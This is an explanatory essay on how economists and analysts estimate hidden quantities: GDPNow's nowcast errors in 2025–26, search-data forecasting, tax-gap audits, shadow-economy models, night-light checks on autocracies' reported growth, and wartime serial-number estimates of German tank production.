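Always predicting 2% growth would have missed by 1.2 percentage points on average, while GDPNow missed by 0.9, or 0.7 with the gold correction. That is a modest gain for a model with 126 monthly inputs, but its advantage appears mainly when something unusual happens. In the second quarter of 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy, GDP fell at an annual rate of 32.9%, according to the first official estimate. Nobody had forecast anything like that in mid-2019, but GDPNow's last estimate was within about a point of the official figure.

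### Gold in early 2025

In late February 2025, GDPNow's estimate for the first quarter fell from 2.3% growth to a 1.5% contraction within a week. Pendered, in an Atlanta Fed article also titled *GDPNow*, traces the fall to gold imports. These had recently been $1 billion to $4 billion a month, but they passed $13 billion in December 2024 and reached almost $34 billion in January because owners wanted to bring their gold into the country before expected tariffs.

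Gold that moves from a foreign vault to an American one isn't consumed or used in production. The BEA doesn't count buying it as spending, so it also leaves the gold out of imports when it calculates GDP. GDPNow didn't exclude the gold, so it subtracted it as an import with no matching purchase to offset it, as if the bicycle in the earlier example had been imported but never sold.

The surge in gold imports was hard to spot in the official data, as the Atlanta Fed (2025) explains. Much of the gold arrived as bars that customs statistics file under "finished metal shapes", so the usual line for gold showed only part of the increase. The advance trade report of 28 February grouped the bars with other industrial materials. The full report of 6 March made it possible to separate them, and the rise in gold imports accounted for 60% of the widening in the goods trade deficit.

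Better evidence had been public for some time. Refiners in Switzerland were recasting gold bars from London into the sizes that the New York market accepts, and Swiss gold exports to the United States rose from under $400 million a month in early 2024 to $17.2 billion in January 2025. Swiss trade figures often come out a week or more before the US advance report, and newspapers had already reported the shipments. But GDPNow uses only a fixed list of inputs, so none of this could affect its estimate.

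Higgins corrected the model by subtracting gold from both imports and exports. The advance report doesn't separate gold from other industrial materials, so the new version ignores the report's figure for that category and predicts it from other series. The bank published both versions from 6 March and made the corrected one standard on 30 April. If gold imports had stayed at their January and February level through March, a full correction would have raised the growth estimate by 3.6 percentage points. The gap between the two versions in April was a little over half that, partly because the model predicted lower gold imports in March and partly because it doesn't rely entirely on monthly trade data.

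The old version's last estimate was −2.7%, and the corrected version's was −1.5%. The first official figure was −0.3%, and Fox Business' *US economy grew much faster than expected in the third quarter* gives a later figure of −0.6%. Gold thus explains about half of the miss. Most of the rest came from inventories. Importers had rushed in other products ahead of the tariffs, and the monthly inventory data didn't show where they had gone. The BEA assumed that many of them were in warehouses and manually raised its March inventory figure. Inventories added 2.25 points to official growth, against 0.30 in GDPNow. The Wall Street Journal cited an estimate that the BEA's adjustment alone added 1.2 points. A model that copies the BEA's published method can't copy such an adjustment before the BEA makes it.

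### The shutdown in late 2025

Many of the agencies that collect US economic data were closed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 because Congress had not funded them. For weeks in October, GDPNow had little new data except private surveys. The Bureau of Labor Statistics never collected consumer prices for October, so the BEA later used an average of September's and November's. The BEA also postponed its first estimate of fourth-quarter growth from 29 January to 20 February.

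GDPNow's estimate for that quarter was 2.7% on 5 January 2026. Three days later, after delayed trade data came out, it was 5.4%, because trade's expected contribution to growth had jumped from −0.3 to +2.0 percentage points. It was still 5.4% on 21 January, when investingLive (2026) reported that Samuel Tombs, Pantheon's chief US economist, thought it "far too optimistic". There were almost no official data for December yet and few for November. Tombs also doubted the estimate for consumer spending, and pointed out that the model showed both trade and inventories adding to growth, when the two usually move in opposite directions.

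Trade reports lowered the estimate to 4.2% on 29 January and from 3.6% to 3.0% on 19 February, the last update before the release. The next day the BEA announced growth of 1.4%, so the estimate had been 4.0 percentage points too high on 21 January and was still 1.6 points too high in the final update.

The two gaps have different causes. On 21 January the model estimated that trade would add 1.9 points to growth, but the official contribution was about 0.2, according to figures in *GDP Slows Dramatically in 2025 Q4 to 1.4 Percent, Big Disappointment* (Mish, 2026). That error accounts for 1.7 points of the original gap. By the last update the trade estimate was almost exactly right, and most of the remaining gap came from government spending. The Atlanta Fed (2026) estimated in mid-January that government spending would add 0.27 points and hardly changed that estimate afterwards, but government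 spending subtracted 0.90.

The shutdown was widely known, but its effect did not show up in the model's estimate. The BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026) estimates that the work federal employees didn't do took about 1.0 percentage point off growth. Those employees later received back pay, so the government's wage bill did not fall, and the BEA recorded the same money for less work as a temporary rise in the price of government services. A model that relies on spending data would not detect the lost work, and the bank's rule against adjusting the estimate meant that Higgins could not subtract it manually.

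Economists could allow for the shutdown, but they did no better. In a Reuters survey reported by investingLive (2026), the average forecast was 3.0%, the same as GDPNow's, and the lowest was 1.5%. Either the economists had not fully allowed for the shutdown or they had overestimated the rest of the economy by about as much.

Cetina, in *Is Atlanta Fed GDPNow broken again?*, blamed precious metals for a second time. The gold correction did not cover silver, and exports of silver bars would push the estimate up just as gold imports had pushed it down. The BEA found a rise in exports of silver bars held as an investment and removed it from GDP. Silver exports may help explain the 5.4%, but they can't explain the final miss, because by then the model's trade estimate was slightly below the official one.

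The BEA (2026) then cut the official figure to 0.7% in March, and the third estimate, reprinted in CTASC's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026), was 0.5%. GDPNow's final estimate was 1.6 points above the official figure before these revisions and 2.5 points above the third estimate. Delayed data do resolve a nowcast, but here they did so in stages, so the measured error depended on which official estimate was used.

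### The record in 2026

GDPNow's results in 2026 have been mixed. Its first-quarter estimate began at 3.1% and fell to 1.2%, which was 0.8 points too low. Its second-quarter estimate was 3.7% on 30 April and 4.3% on 21 May, then fell to about 1.4% as imports of equipment for AI surged, close to the 1.5% growth the BEA (2026) reported. Its last third-quarter estimate was about 3.2%, and the first official figure was 3.4%, according to the BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The BEA has since raised its second-quarter figure to 2.2% and its third-quarter figure to 4.3%, both further from GDPNow's last estimates.

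The economist Jeremy Horpedahl compares several predictors of GDP growth. In July, in Economist Writing Every Day's *GDP Growth in the Second Quarter* (2026), he wrote that GDPNow had been his favourite but had done "pretty poorly" for three quarters. Measured against the latest official figures for the 14 quarters since 2023, the betting exchange Kalshi had the lowest average error, slightly lower than that of a Wall Street Journal survey of economists. The St. Louis Fed's model had the highest average error of the five he compared, yet it came closest in five of the quarters, so a few accurate predictions are weak evidence that a predictor is reliable. Horpedahl had also found that the average of GDPNow and Kalshi was more accurate than any single predictor.

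### Search data

GDPNow relies on official reports, but search queries can show what people are doing much sooner. *Predicting the Present with Google Trends* (2012), by Hyunyoung Choi and Hal Varian of Google, proposed using them. Its baseline models predicted a series such as monthly car sales from its own values one month and twelve months earlier. Adding an index of how often people had searched for related topics that month made the errors 5% to 20% smaller. For car sales, the error fell by about a tenth overall and by about a fifth during the 2007–09 recession, when last month's sales were a poor guide to this month's.

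*Predicting the Present with Google Trends* has been cited more than 3,000 times, according to Varian (2023) in *Nowcasting with Google Trends*. Coupé (2018) set out to replicate it in *Replicating "Predicting the present with Google trends"*. Replication is difficult because Google Trends publishes a rescaled index based on a sample of searches, so someone who downloads the same query later may get different numbers.

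Choi and Varian chose their search terms by judgment. Scott and Varian (2015) automated the choice in *Bayesian Variable Selection for Nowcasting Economic Time Series*. They predicted an index of consumer confidence from 151 search categories, with only 100 months of data. Their method starts from a high prior probability that any given category is useless, fits many small models and averages them. The average error was 4.5%, against 5.2% for a baseline that used only the previous month. This 14% reduction in error probably overstates the improvement, because they estimated the weights from the whole period, including the months being predicted.

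Automatic selection also turns up coincidences. When Scott and Varian used Google to find the searches that best matched background checks on gun buyers, the top ten included "bread" and "baking", because the hunting season starts around Thanksgiving. Chance correlations get stronger as the number of candidates grows. With 100 months of data, the best match among 151 unrelated random series will typically have a correlation of about 0.27 with the target, while the best among 50 million will have one above 0.5.

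Google launched Google Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness before the delayed official figures came out. It chose its search terms from about 50 million candidates. In the winter of 2012–13, its estimates reached about double the official share. David Lazer, Ryan Kennedy and colleagues reported in Science in 2014 that the estimates had been too high in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011.

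They gave two main explanations. Some of the chosen searches tracked winter rather than flu, so the model was partly detecting the season. Google had also changed its search page, for example by suggesting related searches, which led more people to flu-related queries whether or not more people were ill. The relationship the model had learned from older data no longer held. Alarmed press coverage may also have increased searches.

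New official figures revealed the error for most of that time, and one week's overestimate was a good predictor of the next week's. Lazer and colleagues showed that projecting forward from official figures that were already weeks old would have been more accurate than Flu Trends. A model that combined the two was more accurate than either.

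## Tax evasion and the shadow economy

Statistics offices eventually publish GDP, but nobody publishes a full account of the income that people hid from the tax office. Economists estimate two overlapping quantities. The *tax gap* is the tax that people and firms owe minus the tax they pay voluntarily and on time. Medina and Schneider's *Shadow Economies Around the World* (2018) defines the *shadow economy* as activity that people hide from the authorities to avoid taxes or regulations, or because institutions are weak or corrupt. It is mostly legal work, such as a plumber's cash jobs, that would add to GDP if someone recorded it.

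### Why audits have to be random

A tax office knows how much evasion its auditors find, but auditors normally pick returns that look suspicious. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 returns, 10,000 look suspicious, and 60% of those understate the tax by $5,000 each. Of the other 90,000, 5% understate it by $2,000 each. Total evasion is $39 million, with $30 million from the suspicious returns and $9 million from the rest.

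Suppose auditors check 1,000 suspicious returns, catch every error, and find $3 million, or $3,000 per return. Multiplying that average by all 100,000 returns gives $300 million, nearly eight times the true figure. Multiplying it by the 10,000 suspicious returns gives the right total for that group, $30 million, but the audits contain no information about the other 90,000 people. If half of those people were cheating, total evasion would be $120 million and the audit results would be the same.

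If the auditors instead pick 1,000 returns at random, they will get about 100 suspicious ones and 900 others, and find about $390,000. Multiplying by 100 gives the correct $39 million, with a standard error of about $4 million due to chance in the selection. They can nearly halve that error without more audits by drawing 500 returns at random from each group, then counting each suspicious return as 20 returns and each of the others as 180. Statisticians call this a *stratified* random sample. It works because the auditors know the size of each group, so they can correct for auditing a larger share of the suspicious returns.

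### The US tax gap

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits suspicious returns to collect money and, separately, audits a stratified random sample to measure evasion. Erard's *Compliance Measurement and Workload Selection with Operational Audit Data* reports that the earlier random programme covered about 50,000 individuals roughly every three years. The current one, the National Research Program, began with returns for 2001. The IRS groups returns by features such as reported income, self-employment and claims for certain tax credits, then draws at random within each group, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Tax Gap* (2024).

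The IRS's audit sample has shrunk from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to about 4,000 a year because the agency has fewer resources. To learn more from fewer audits, it began using AI models in 2019 to score each return on its risk of error and the amount of tax at stake. For 2021 it drew 1,500 returns at random from groups formed partly from these scores, so that every return had some chance of selection. It then added 2,500 returns that the models rated as likely to need a large correction. The IRS should learn more about high earners from the second batch, but that batch alone, like any audit of suspicious returns, isn't representative of all returns.

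Even a random audit can miss unreported income that the examiner doesn't notice. *Detection-controlled estimation*, which Feinstein (2004) presented at an IRS conference, corrects for this by comparing examiners. Suppose two examiners audit similar random returns, and one finds an average of $1,000 of unreported income per return while the other finds $500. The second examiner presumably misses at least half of the unreported income. The average across both examiners is $750, and the correction raises it to $1,000, the average if the better examiner had audited every return. The actual model makes this correction for separate lines of the tax return and controls for other differences between the cases.

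For 2014 to 2016, the correction raised the IRS's estimate of the tax lost each year to underreporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion, which implies a detection rate of 52%. For sole proprietors, who own an unincorporated business alone, it raised the estimate from $34 billion to $80 billion, a detection rate of about 43%.

The result could be too low or too high. If every examiner misses the same trick, the correction won't account for it. If the toughest examiners wrongly count honest entries as errors, the correction extends their mistakes to other examiners' returns. An examiner can also look good by luck. Suppose 20 equally able examiners each audit 15 returns, and each return has an even chance of yielding an error. The luckiest examiner will typically find errors in about 11 returns, against an average of 7.5. The IRS generally requires at least 15 returns of the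 same type per examiner, and fewer examiners will reach that number with the smaller samples.

GAO notes that the IRS can't test its correction for undetected evasion in the field, because it can't audit the same taxpayer twice. The IRS has run a pilot that comes close, in which specialists in wealthy taxpayers and the examiners who normally do the random audits independently reviewed returns with incomes above $30 million and marked the points worth investigating. The two groups generally marked different points. The correction compares ordinary examiners only with each other, so it can't include any problems that only the specialists would find.

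The latest IRS estimate of the tax gap, published in October 2024, is $696 billion for 2022 (IRS, 2024). Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, attributes $539 billion of it to underreporting, $94 billion to late or missing payment and $63 billion to missing returns. The IRS expects to collect about $90 billion eventually, which leaves a net gap of $606 billion, or 13% of the tax owed. The IRS gives no margin of error.

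The IRS projected its 2022 tax gap estimate from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, adjusting for 2022 filing patterns. The projections generally assume that people still comply at the old rates. The estimated gross gap was $200 billion larger in 2022 than in 2014–16, but this is weak evidence that people became less honest, because the method would produce a larger gap whenever incomes rose. The IRS was due to publish an update in autumn 2025 but had not done so by mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026). The agency's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, has questioned how useful the estimates are.

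The tax gap includes honest mistakes as well as fraud. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) tries to isolate the fraud, using simulations based on known cases, the tax gap and estimates of the shadow economy. It puts the annual loss between $116 billion and $304 billion. The top of that range is 2.6 times the bottom, even though some of the inputs draw on tens of thousands of random audits.

### Income that someone else reports

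US taxpayers misreport about 1% of income when an employer or bank also reports it to the IRS in full, and about 55% when there is little or no such report. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) found the same pattern in Denmark, in an experiment on a random, stratified sample of more than 40,000 people. The tax authority thoroughly audited half of them and left the rest unaudited. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people from both halves.

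The auditors found that people evaded tax on 0.3% of the income that third parties had reported and on 37% of the income that people had to report themselves, according to the abstract of an earlier version of the paper. Third parties reported 95% of all income. These figures imply an overall evasion rate of about 2%, with almost nine-tenths of the evasion in the remaining 5% of income. The true gap is probably wider, because auditors should miss less evasion when they can check a return against an employer's report than when they have only the taxpayer's word.

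The letters provided a separate check on the audits. The threat of an audit and an audit the year before each led people to declare more self-reported income, but neither changed how much they declared of the income that third parties reported. If the auditors had overlooked a lot of evasion in wages, we would expect some people to have declared higher wages when threatened.

The Danish results help explain why an average evasion rate can be misleading. A country's rate depends heavily on how many people are self-employed, so Denmark's rate is a poor guide to evasion in a country where most people sell goods for cash. Many countries have no random audits, so economists there have to look for other traces of hidden work.

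### Counting cash

People who hide income from the tax office usually avoid bank transfers, so a growing shadow economy should increase the demand for cash. The economist Vito Tanzi turned this idea into a method in 1980. Economists use past data to fit an equation that relates cash holdings to incomes, interest rates, payment habits and taxes. They then use the equation to estimate how much cash people would hold if taxes were at the lowest level in the data. Suppose people hold $50 billion in cash and the estimate is $40 billion. Economists attribute the extra $10 billion to the shadow economy. If each dollar supports $10 of output a year, the shadow economy produces $100 billion a year.

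The estimate depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that there was no shadow economy in the year with the lowest taxes. If there was already $50 billion of hidden work then, the estimate is about $50 billion too low. The second is that money circulates equally fast in both economies. If a dollar in the shadow economy supports $15 of output instead of $10, the estimate rises to $150 billion. Some hidden deals don't involve cash, which also makes the estimate too low. A change in how people use their bank accounts can also show up in the equation as a change in hidden work.

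The economist Edgar Feige had proposed a related method in 1979. It assumes a fixed ratio between the value of all payments and total output, official and hidden, and compares total payments with official GDP. It also needs a year in which the size of the shadow economy is known.

### One unseen variable

The *multiple indicators, multiple causes* model, or MIMIC, combines several traces. Its users list things that should push people into the shadow economy, such as taxes, regulation and unemployment, and things that should change when people go there, such as cash holdings and official employment. The model treats the shadow economy as an unseen number, S, that connects the two lists. Each cause x affects S through a coefficient γ, and S affects each indicator y through a coefficient λ:

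S = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + error

y = λS + error

Substituting the first equation into the second gives y = λγ₁x₁ + λγ₂x₂ + … + error. Nobody observes S, so the data can determine the products λγ but not λ and γ separately. Suppose a one-point rise in taxes goes with a 0.2-point rise in cash holdings. The tax rise might add 0.5 points to the shadow economy, with each of those points adding 0.4 to cash, or it might add 1 point, with each point adding 0.2. Both fit the data equally well, but the shadow economy grows twice as much in the second case.

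The model therefore produces an index without a unit. To turn it into a percentage of GDP, researchers take a starting value from another method, usually currency demand. If the index rises from 1.0 to 1.1 and the starting value is 10% of GDP, the estimate rises to 11%. With a starting value of 30%, it rises to 33%.

Medina and Schneider applied the model to 158 countries for 1991 to 2015. The average shadow economy was 31.9% of GDP. Bolivia (62.3%) and Zimbabwe (60.6%) had the largest, and Switzerland (7.2%) and Austria (8.9%) the smallest.

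The econometrician Trevor Breusch has criticised the scaling since 2005, because the choice of starting value determines the answer. Medina and Schneider accept that the best way to choose one is unclear. Breusch and Feige also object to the way researchers set up the currency-demand equations, which is a problem for MIMIC because its starting values usually come from those equations.

Gebhard Kirchgässner pointed out that the model assumes taxes cause shadow work, so an estimate built from tax rates will rise when taxes rise. Using such estimates to show that high taxes enlarge the shadow economy is therefore circular. Medina and Schneider agree that this test needs a series built without tax data. Kirchgässner suggested using electricity consumption, which rises with both hidden and official production.

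Medina and Schneider have also changed the MIMIC method, which in earlier versions used GDP as both a cause and an indicator. They replaced the GDP indicator with satellite measurements of light at night. They also made separate estimates by predictive mean matching, which fills in a country's missing figure from similar countries that have one. In 2017, Dybka and colleagues proposed a hybrid that takes the average and the spread of the shadow economy from a currency-demand equation, so researchers don't have to choose a single starting value. Medina and Schneider call it promising, but 97% to 98% of the variation in its estimates comes from the currency equation, so MIMIC adds little. The hybrid also gives much lower figures on average than MIMIC alone.

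MIMIC estimates also include things that Medina and Schneider's definition of the shadow economy excludes, such as do-it-yourself work, neighbours' help, smuggling and legally bought materials. When they subtract these, their average estimates for 2009 to 2015 fall by about a third, from 24.9% to about 16% of GDP in Estonia and from 9.4% to 6% in Germany.

Statistical offices in many rich countries compare different records of the same industry and run special surveys to estimate the activity that their normal sources miss. The table shows some of these independent estimates beside Medina and Schneider's, as a partial check. All figures are percentages of GDP.

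| Country | Statistical office, 2011–12 | MIMIC, 2017 | MIMIC after subtraction, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 17.5 | 19.8 | 12.9 |
| Slovakia | 15.6 | 13.0 | 8.5 |
| Poland | 15.4 | 22.2 | 14.4 |
| Norway | 1.0 | 12.2 | 7.9 |

Differences in years and definitions can hardly explain the gap for Norway. The methods also rank countries differently by amount of hidden work. Slovakia and Poland are level in the official estimates, but the MIMIC estimate is nine points higher for Poland than for Slovakia. Surveys of company managers, who know how much pay and profit their own firms conceal, give averages of 27.8% for Latvia and 17.4% for Estonia from 2009 to 2015, while the MIMIC estimate for 2017 is higher for Estonia than for Latvia.

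*Shedding Light on the Shadow Economy* (Medina and Schneider, 2020) compares estimates from a modified model with figures from 23 statistical offices and reports similar results. A method can match official figures on average and still be far off for a particular country, as it is for Norway, and most of the 158 countries covered have no careful official estimate for comparison. The estimates are more useful for broad contrasts, such as between Switzerland and Bolivia, than for ranking neighbours or judging a change of one or two percentage points.

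### Light at night and reported growth

Governments can conceal economic facts too, by exaggerating growth. Satellites record the light that streets, homes and factories give off at night, and a statistics office can't easily alter that record. *Dynamics and Spatial Distribution of Global Nighttime Lights* (2013) reviews early work, including a 2012 study by Henderson and co-authors that estimated growth from light. In Myanmar, official growth from 1992 to 2006 averaged 10% a year, but the estimate from lights was 3.3%. In Burundi, official GDP shrank by 0.3% a year, while the estimate from lights was growth of 2.9%. Burundi's government had no obvious reason to invent a shrinking economy, so a gap between lights and GDP can come from poor statistics as well as from lying.

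*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) therefore compares groups of countries instead of single ones. Its data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary. The paper estimates the *elasticity* of GDP with respect to light, meaning the percentage change in reported GDP that goes with a 1% change in light, and tests whether it differs with political freedom.

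The same growth in night-time light went with more reported economic growth in autocracies than in democracies. For example, if a given increase in light usually goes with reported growth of 2% in democracies and 2.7% in autocracies, the extra 0.7 points are exaggeration, provided that light tracks real output the same way in both. That gap matches Martinez's main estimate, that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%. After 20 years, an economy that grew by 2% a year but reported 2.7% would look about 15% larger than it was.

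The argument holds only if light and output have the same relationship in both groups. Autocracies may have different industries, weaker statistics offices or fewer homes with electricity. In a 2018 draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Estimates?*, Martinez tested these explanations along with urbanisation, and none accounted for the difference. The gap was also larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate, such as before elections and in years of low growth.

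Martinez also split GDP into its parts. In an interview with the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, he explains that autocracies exaggerate government consumption and public investment, but not figures that outsiders can check, such as trade, which the other country also records. Danish taxpayers similarly cheated almost only on income that nobody else had reported.

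Later work on light casts some doubt on the size of the effect. *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (2026) finds that the elasticity between light and income is close to one in small areas of Italy and the United States, and roughly one in Brazil. In Indonesia it rises towards one as the areas get larger. The relationship depends on the size of the areas and how unevenly activity is spread within them. The paper isn't about dictators' statistics, but it warns against applying a simple conversion from light to income in poorer, more agricultural or dimly lit places without further calibration. Many autocracies fit that description.

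Noise in the satellite readings could also matter because it weakens the estimated link between light and GDP. If 80% of the variation in light reflected real activity in autocracies and only 60% did in democracies, the estimated elasticity would be a third higher in autocracies even if no government misreported GDP. This is possible because growth tends to vary less in rich, stable countries, so noise would make up more of the change in their light. Noise would not as easily explain why the gap between autocracies and democracies widens before elections.

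A shrinking shadow economy can also raise official GDP when output hasn't grown. Suppose total output stays at 100 for ten years while the hidden part falls from 40 to 30 because shops start issuing receipts. If the statistics office counts only declared activity, official GDP rises from 60 to 70, or about 1.6% a year, with no increase in night-time light and no false reporting. Many offices add an allowance for hidden work, which reduces the effect.

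Martinez's 35% can't be used to correct a single country's figures, because it is an average over many autocracies, some of which may report honestly. Checking an individual case requires evidence of falsification, which occasionally comes out. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) measures exaggeration by comparing cities' reported GDP with their light, and examines how the measure behaves in documented cases of local falsification. It also ranks the cities by reported GDP and by light, which avoids assuming an exact formula linking the two. A city that ranks 20th by reported GDP and 50th by light would look suspicious. Documented cases have the same weakness as audits of suspicious returns. They come from places where someone was already looking, so we can't use them to tell how often the measure misses officials who lied more carefully.

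## German tank production in the Second World War

Tax offices can inspect a random sample of returns, but the Allies could not inspect German factories during the Second World War. Germany hid its arms output, so Allied intelligence estimated it from prewar figures, prisoners' accounts and secret sources. Ruggles and Brodie (1947) report in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* that these sources contradicted one another so badly that an analyst could find support for almost any output figure for any plant. Analysts therefore tended to choose whatever figure seemed reasonable.

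In early 1943 the Economic Warfare Division at the American Embassy in London began to study the marks on captured equipment. German manufacturers put serial numbers, dates and makers' names on most parts so that the army could trace faults to a factory and order the right spares. If a factory numbers its products 1, 2, 3 and so on, analysts can estimate how many it has made from a few of those numbers.

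### Which numbers ran in sequence

The analysts first had to find out how the Germans assigned the numbers. They started with about 2,000 tyres from aircraft shot down over Britain and from supply dumps in North Africa. Each tyre had a serial number and a two-letter date code, one letter for the month and one for the year. Dunlop's month letters were "Dunlop Arbeit" spelled backwards.

The largest maker, Continental, used the twelve letters of Braunschweig to mark the months, but in an unknown order. If the letters followed the spelling of the word, each month's tyres had their own band of serial numbers, but if they were scrambled, all the tyres could belong to one rising series. After examining more tyres, the analysts found that the gaps between one month's numbers and the next varied no more than the gaps within a month. The series was therefore continuous, and the letters were scrambled.

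Tank chassis numbers were harder to use. Each type of tank had its own series, and a central authority gave each manufacturer bands of numbers within it. When a manufacturer changed the model, it started a new block of 100 and left the rest of the old block unused. The analysts noticed this because low numbers within the blocks were more common than high ones. Among the Mark I tanks in their sample, 37% had numbers in the first quarter of a block and only 18% in the last. If the first quarter was always full, the manufacturers had used only about two-thirds of the numbers, and a count that ignored the gaps would have been about 50% too high.

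The analysts solved the problem with gearboxes, because each type of tank used gearboxes numbered in one or two unbroken series. Once they had allowed for spare gearboxes, they needed only one or two new tanks to update an estimate. By January 1945 they knew how many Panther (Mark V) tanks Germany had produced in November 1944.

### Estimating the total from a few numbers

Suppose the Allies have captured four gearboxes, numbered 12, 31, 47 and 60, from a series that starts at 1. There must be at least 60, but the largest number in a small sample is usually below the largest in existence. The difference can be estimated from the gaps between the captured numbers. The 56 unseen numbers below 60 fall into four gaps: 11 below the smallest captured number, then 18, 15 and 12 between the others. The average gap is 14. If every gearbox is equally likely to turn up, the gap above 60 should be about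 as long as the others on average, so the estimate is 60 + 14 = 74.

With *k* numbers seen and a largest value *m*, there are *m* − *k* unseen numbers in *k* gaps, so the average gap is *m*/*k* − 1. The estimate is therefore

*m* + *m*/*k* − 1.

For *k* = 4 and *m* = 60, the estimate is 60 + 15 − 1 = 74. The statistician Leo Goodman set out the method formally in 1952. *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (2026) explains that *k* and *m* contain all the sample's information about the total. The smaller numbers add nothing to the estimate, but they can reveal a mistake in the assumptions. If the four numbers were 57, 58, 59 and 60, an analyst should suspect that the series did not start at 1 or that all four came from one delivery.

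An estimate based on only four serial numbers is very uncertain. If there were 126 gearboxes, the chance that all four numbers would be 60 or lower is just under 5%, so any total from 60 to 125 is reasonably compatible with the sample. If the Allies had seen 20 numbers, with the same largest value of 60, the estimate would be 62 and the range would be only 60 to 68.

*Estimating the size of a hidden finite set* (2018) gives the variance of the estimate as (*N* − *k*)(*N* + 1)/(*k*(*k* + 2)), where *N* is the true total. The table shows the standard error, which is the square root of this variance, for *N* = 1,000.

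| Numbers seen | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 577 |
| 4 | 204 |
| 10 | 91 |
| 20 | 47 |
| 50 | 19 |

The error is roughly the total divided by *k* + 1, where *k* is the sample size, so doubling the sample nearly halves the error. For an ordinary average, the same increase cuts the error by only about 30%.

### The Panther's wheels

Shortly before the Normandy landings in June 1944, army intelligence heard rumours that Germany was building large numbers of Panther tanks. The British had only two to examine, one from Sicily and one from the Russians. Each tank had 48 rubber-tyred wheels, and each tyre was marked with the number of its mould.

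All 48 tyres on the tank from Russia, which Germany had probably assembled in March 1943, came from one plant. Their mould numbers ran from 1 to 9, and each number appeared at least three times, so the plant almost certainly had just nine moulds. The later tank, probably from February 1944, had tyres from three companies. The highest mould number on about 20 tyres from one company was 77. The formula gives 77 + 3.85 − 1, or about 80 moulds. Ruggles and Brodie point out that this could be at most 4% too high, since the company had at least 77.

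British manufacturers told the analysts how many tyres a mould could make, and the analysts subtracted an allowance for replacements. Comparing the number of moulds with output for other German tanks gave a similar answer. The analysts estimated that Germany was building 270 Panthers a month by February 1944, and German records later showed that the figure was 276. The estimate assumed, correctly, that tank assembly was keeping up with tyre production.

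### Estimates against German records

After the war, the Allies obtained production statistics from the Speer Ministry, which had managed German arms production. Ruggles and Brodie compare these with the serial-number estimates and the joint British and American intelligence estimate of August 1942. The figures are in tanks per month.

| Month | Serial numbers | Conventional intelligence | German records |
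|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

Conventional intelligence estimates were between four and a half and eight times actual production. The serial-number estimates were 39% too high for June 1940, then 10% and 4% too low for the two later months. This comparison makes the method look slightly better than it was, because the embassy group only began work in 1943 and estimated past months using evidence that analysts in August 1942 did not have. The Panther estimate is a better test of how well the method could estimate current output.

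The difference was just as large for other equipment. The embassy group estimated that Germany was making 175,500 tyres a month in early 1943, while other agencies' estimates ranged from 900,000 to 1.2 million. Actual production averaged 186,100 a month that year. The estimate for half-tracks from 1941 to 1944 was 7% too low. The estimate for trucks in 1942 was 22% too high, although Ruggles and Brodie suspect that the German figure left out trucks that did not go directly to the army.

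### What can go wrong

The method works only if the numbering system is complete and the analysts have seen every series in it. The first report on the V-2 rocket estimated that Germany had built at least 670 by mid-September 1944, but the true figure was 1,900. Engineers had used many early rockets in tests, and those rockets, which were numbered in a separate series, never reached England or Belgium. For the four later periods the errors were 14%, 17%, zero and zero, even though the largest study used only 25 rockets.

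Estimates based on the serial numbers of components can be too high if the components are made faster than they are assembled. The serial numbers on finished V-1 flying bombs were too complicated to use, so analysts used those on the components instead. They estimated that Germany had made 18,000 bombs in June and July 1944. The true number was probably no more than 6,000, because a shortage of sheet metal had delayed assembly while the component factories kept producing. Analysts knew that the estimate didn't fit the rate at which Germany was launching bombs, but could not explain why until later.

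Captured equipment isn't a random sample of production. One collector, for example, had a reputation for favouring Panther tanks. *The distribution of order statistics under sampling without replacement* (2022) calls the assumption of random sampling tenuous for captured tanks, though the estimates were accurate. Aircraft tyres made up nearly 60% of the tyre analysts' sample but only 15% of production, so the analysts treated aircraft and truck tyres separately. Each large manufacturer's share of the sample then matched its estimated share of output. For assault guns, which are guns mounted on a tank chassis, field teams neglected to record the marks, and the estimates for 1942 and 1943 were 71% and 62% too low.

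The Germans did not choose which tanks the Allies would capture, and they needed accurate serial numbers to manage their spare parts. Their attempts at secrecy were half-hearted. After 1940 they replaced manufacturers' names with three-letter codes, but Krupp's Magdeburg plant filed its name off the old plate and stamped the code on it.

The formula fails if a series starts at an unknown number, but the total can still be estimated from the sample. *Lessons from the German Tank Problem* (Clark, Gonye and Miller, 2021) does this by taking the distance from the smallest number to the largest and allowing for a gap at both ends. For four numbers from 1,012 to 1,060, this gives an estimate of 79, while the original formula gives 1,324. If the numbers are random, their size carries no information about the total. Analysts need other methods when there is no complete set of numbers to sample, as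 with smuggled AI chips. According to Cook's *Military intelligence from serial numbers*, a later American attempt to count Soviet strategic bombers from their serial numbers backfired. In 1958, US intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 700 bombers of two types before long, which proved far too many.

### Marks on Russian missiles and drones

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, analysts have had a new supply of numbered wreckage to study. On 23 November 2022, Russia attacked Kyiv with Kh-101 cruise missiles. Investigators examined the remains of two and found that one was made between July and September and the other in October or November, according to Conflict Armament Research's *Dating newly produced Russian missiles used in Kyiv attacks* (2022). A single recent date was enough to show that missile production had not stopped, although Western officials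 said that sanctions were crippling it.

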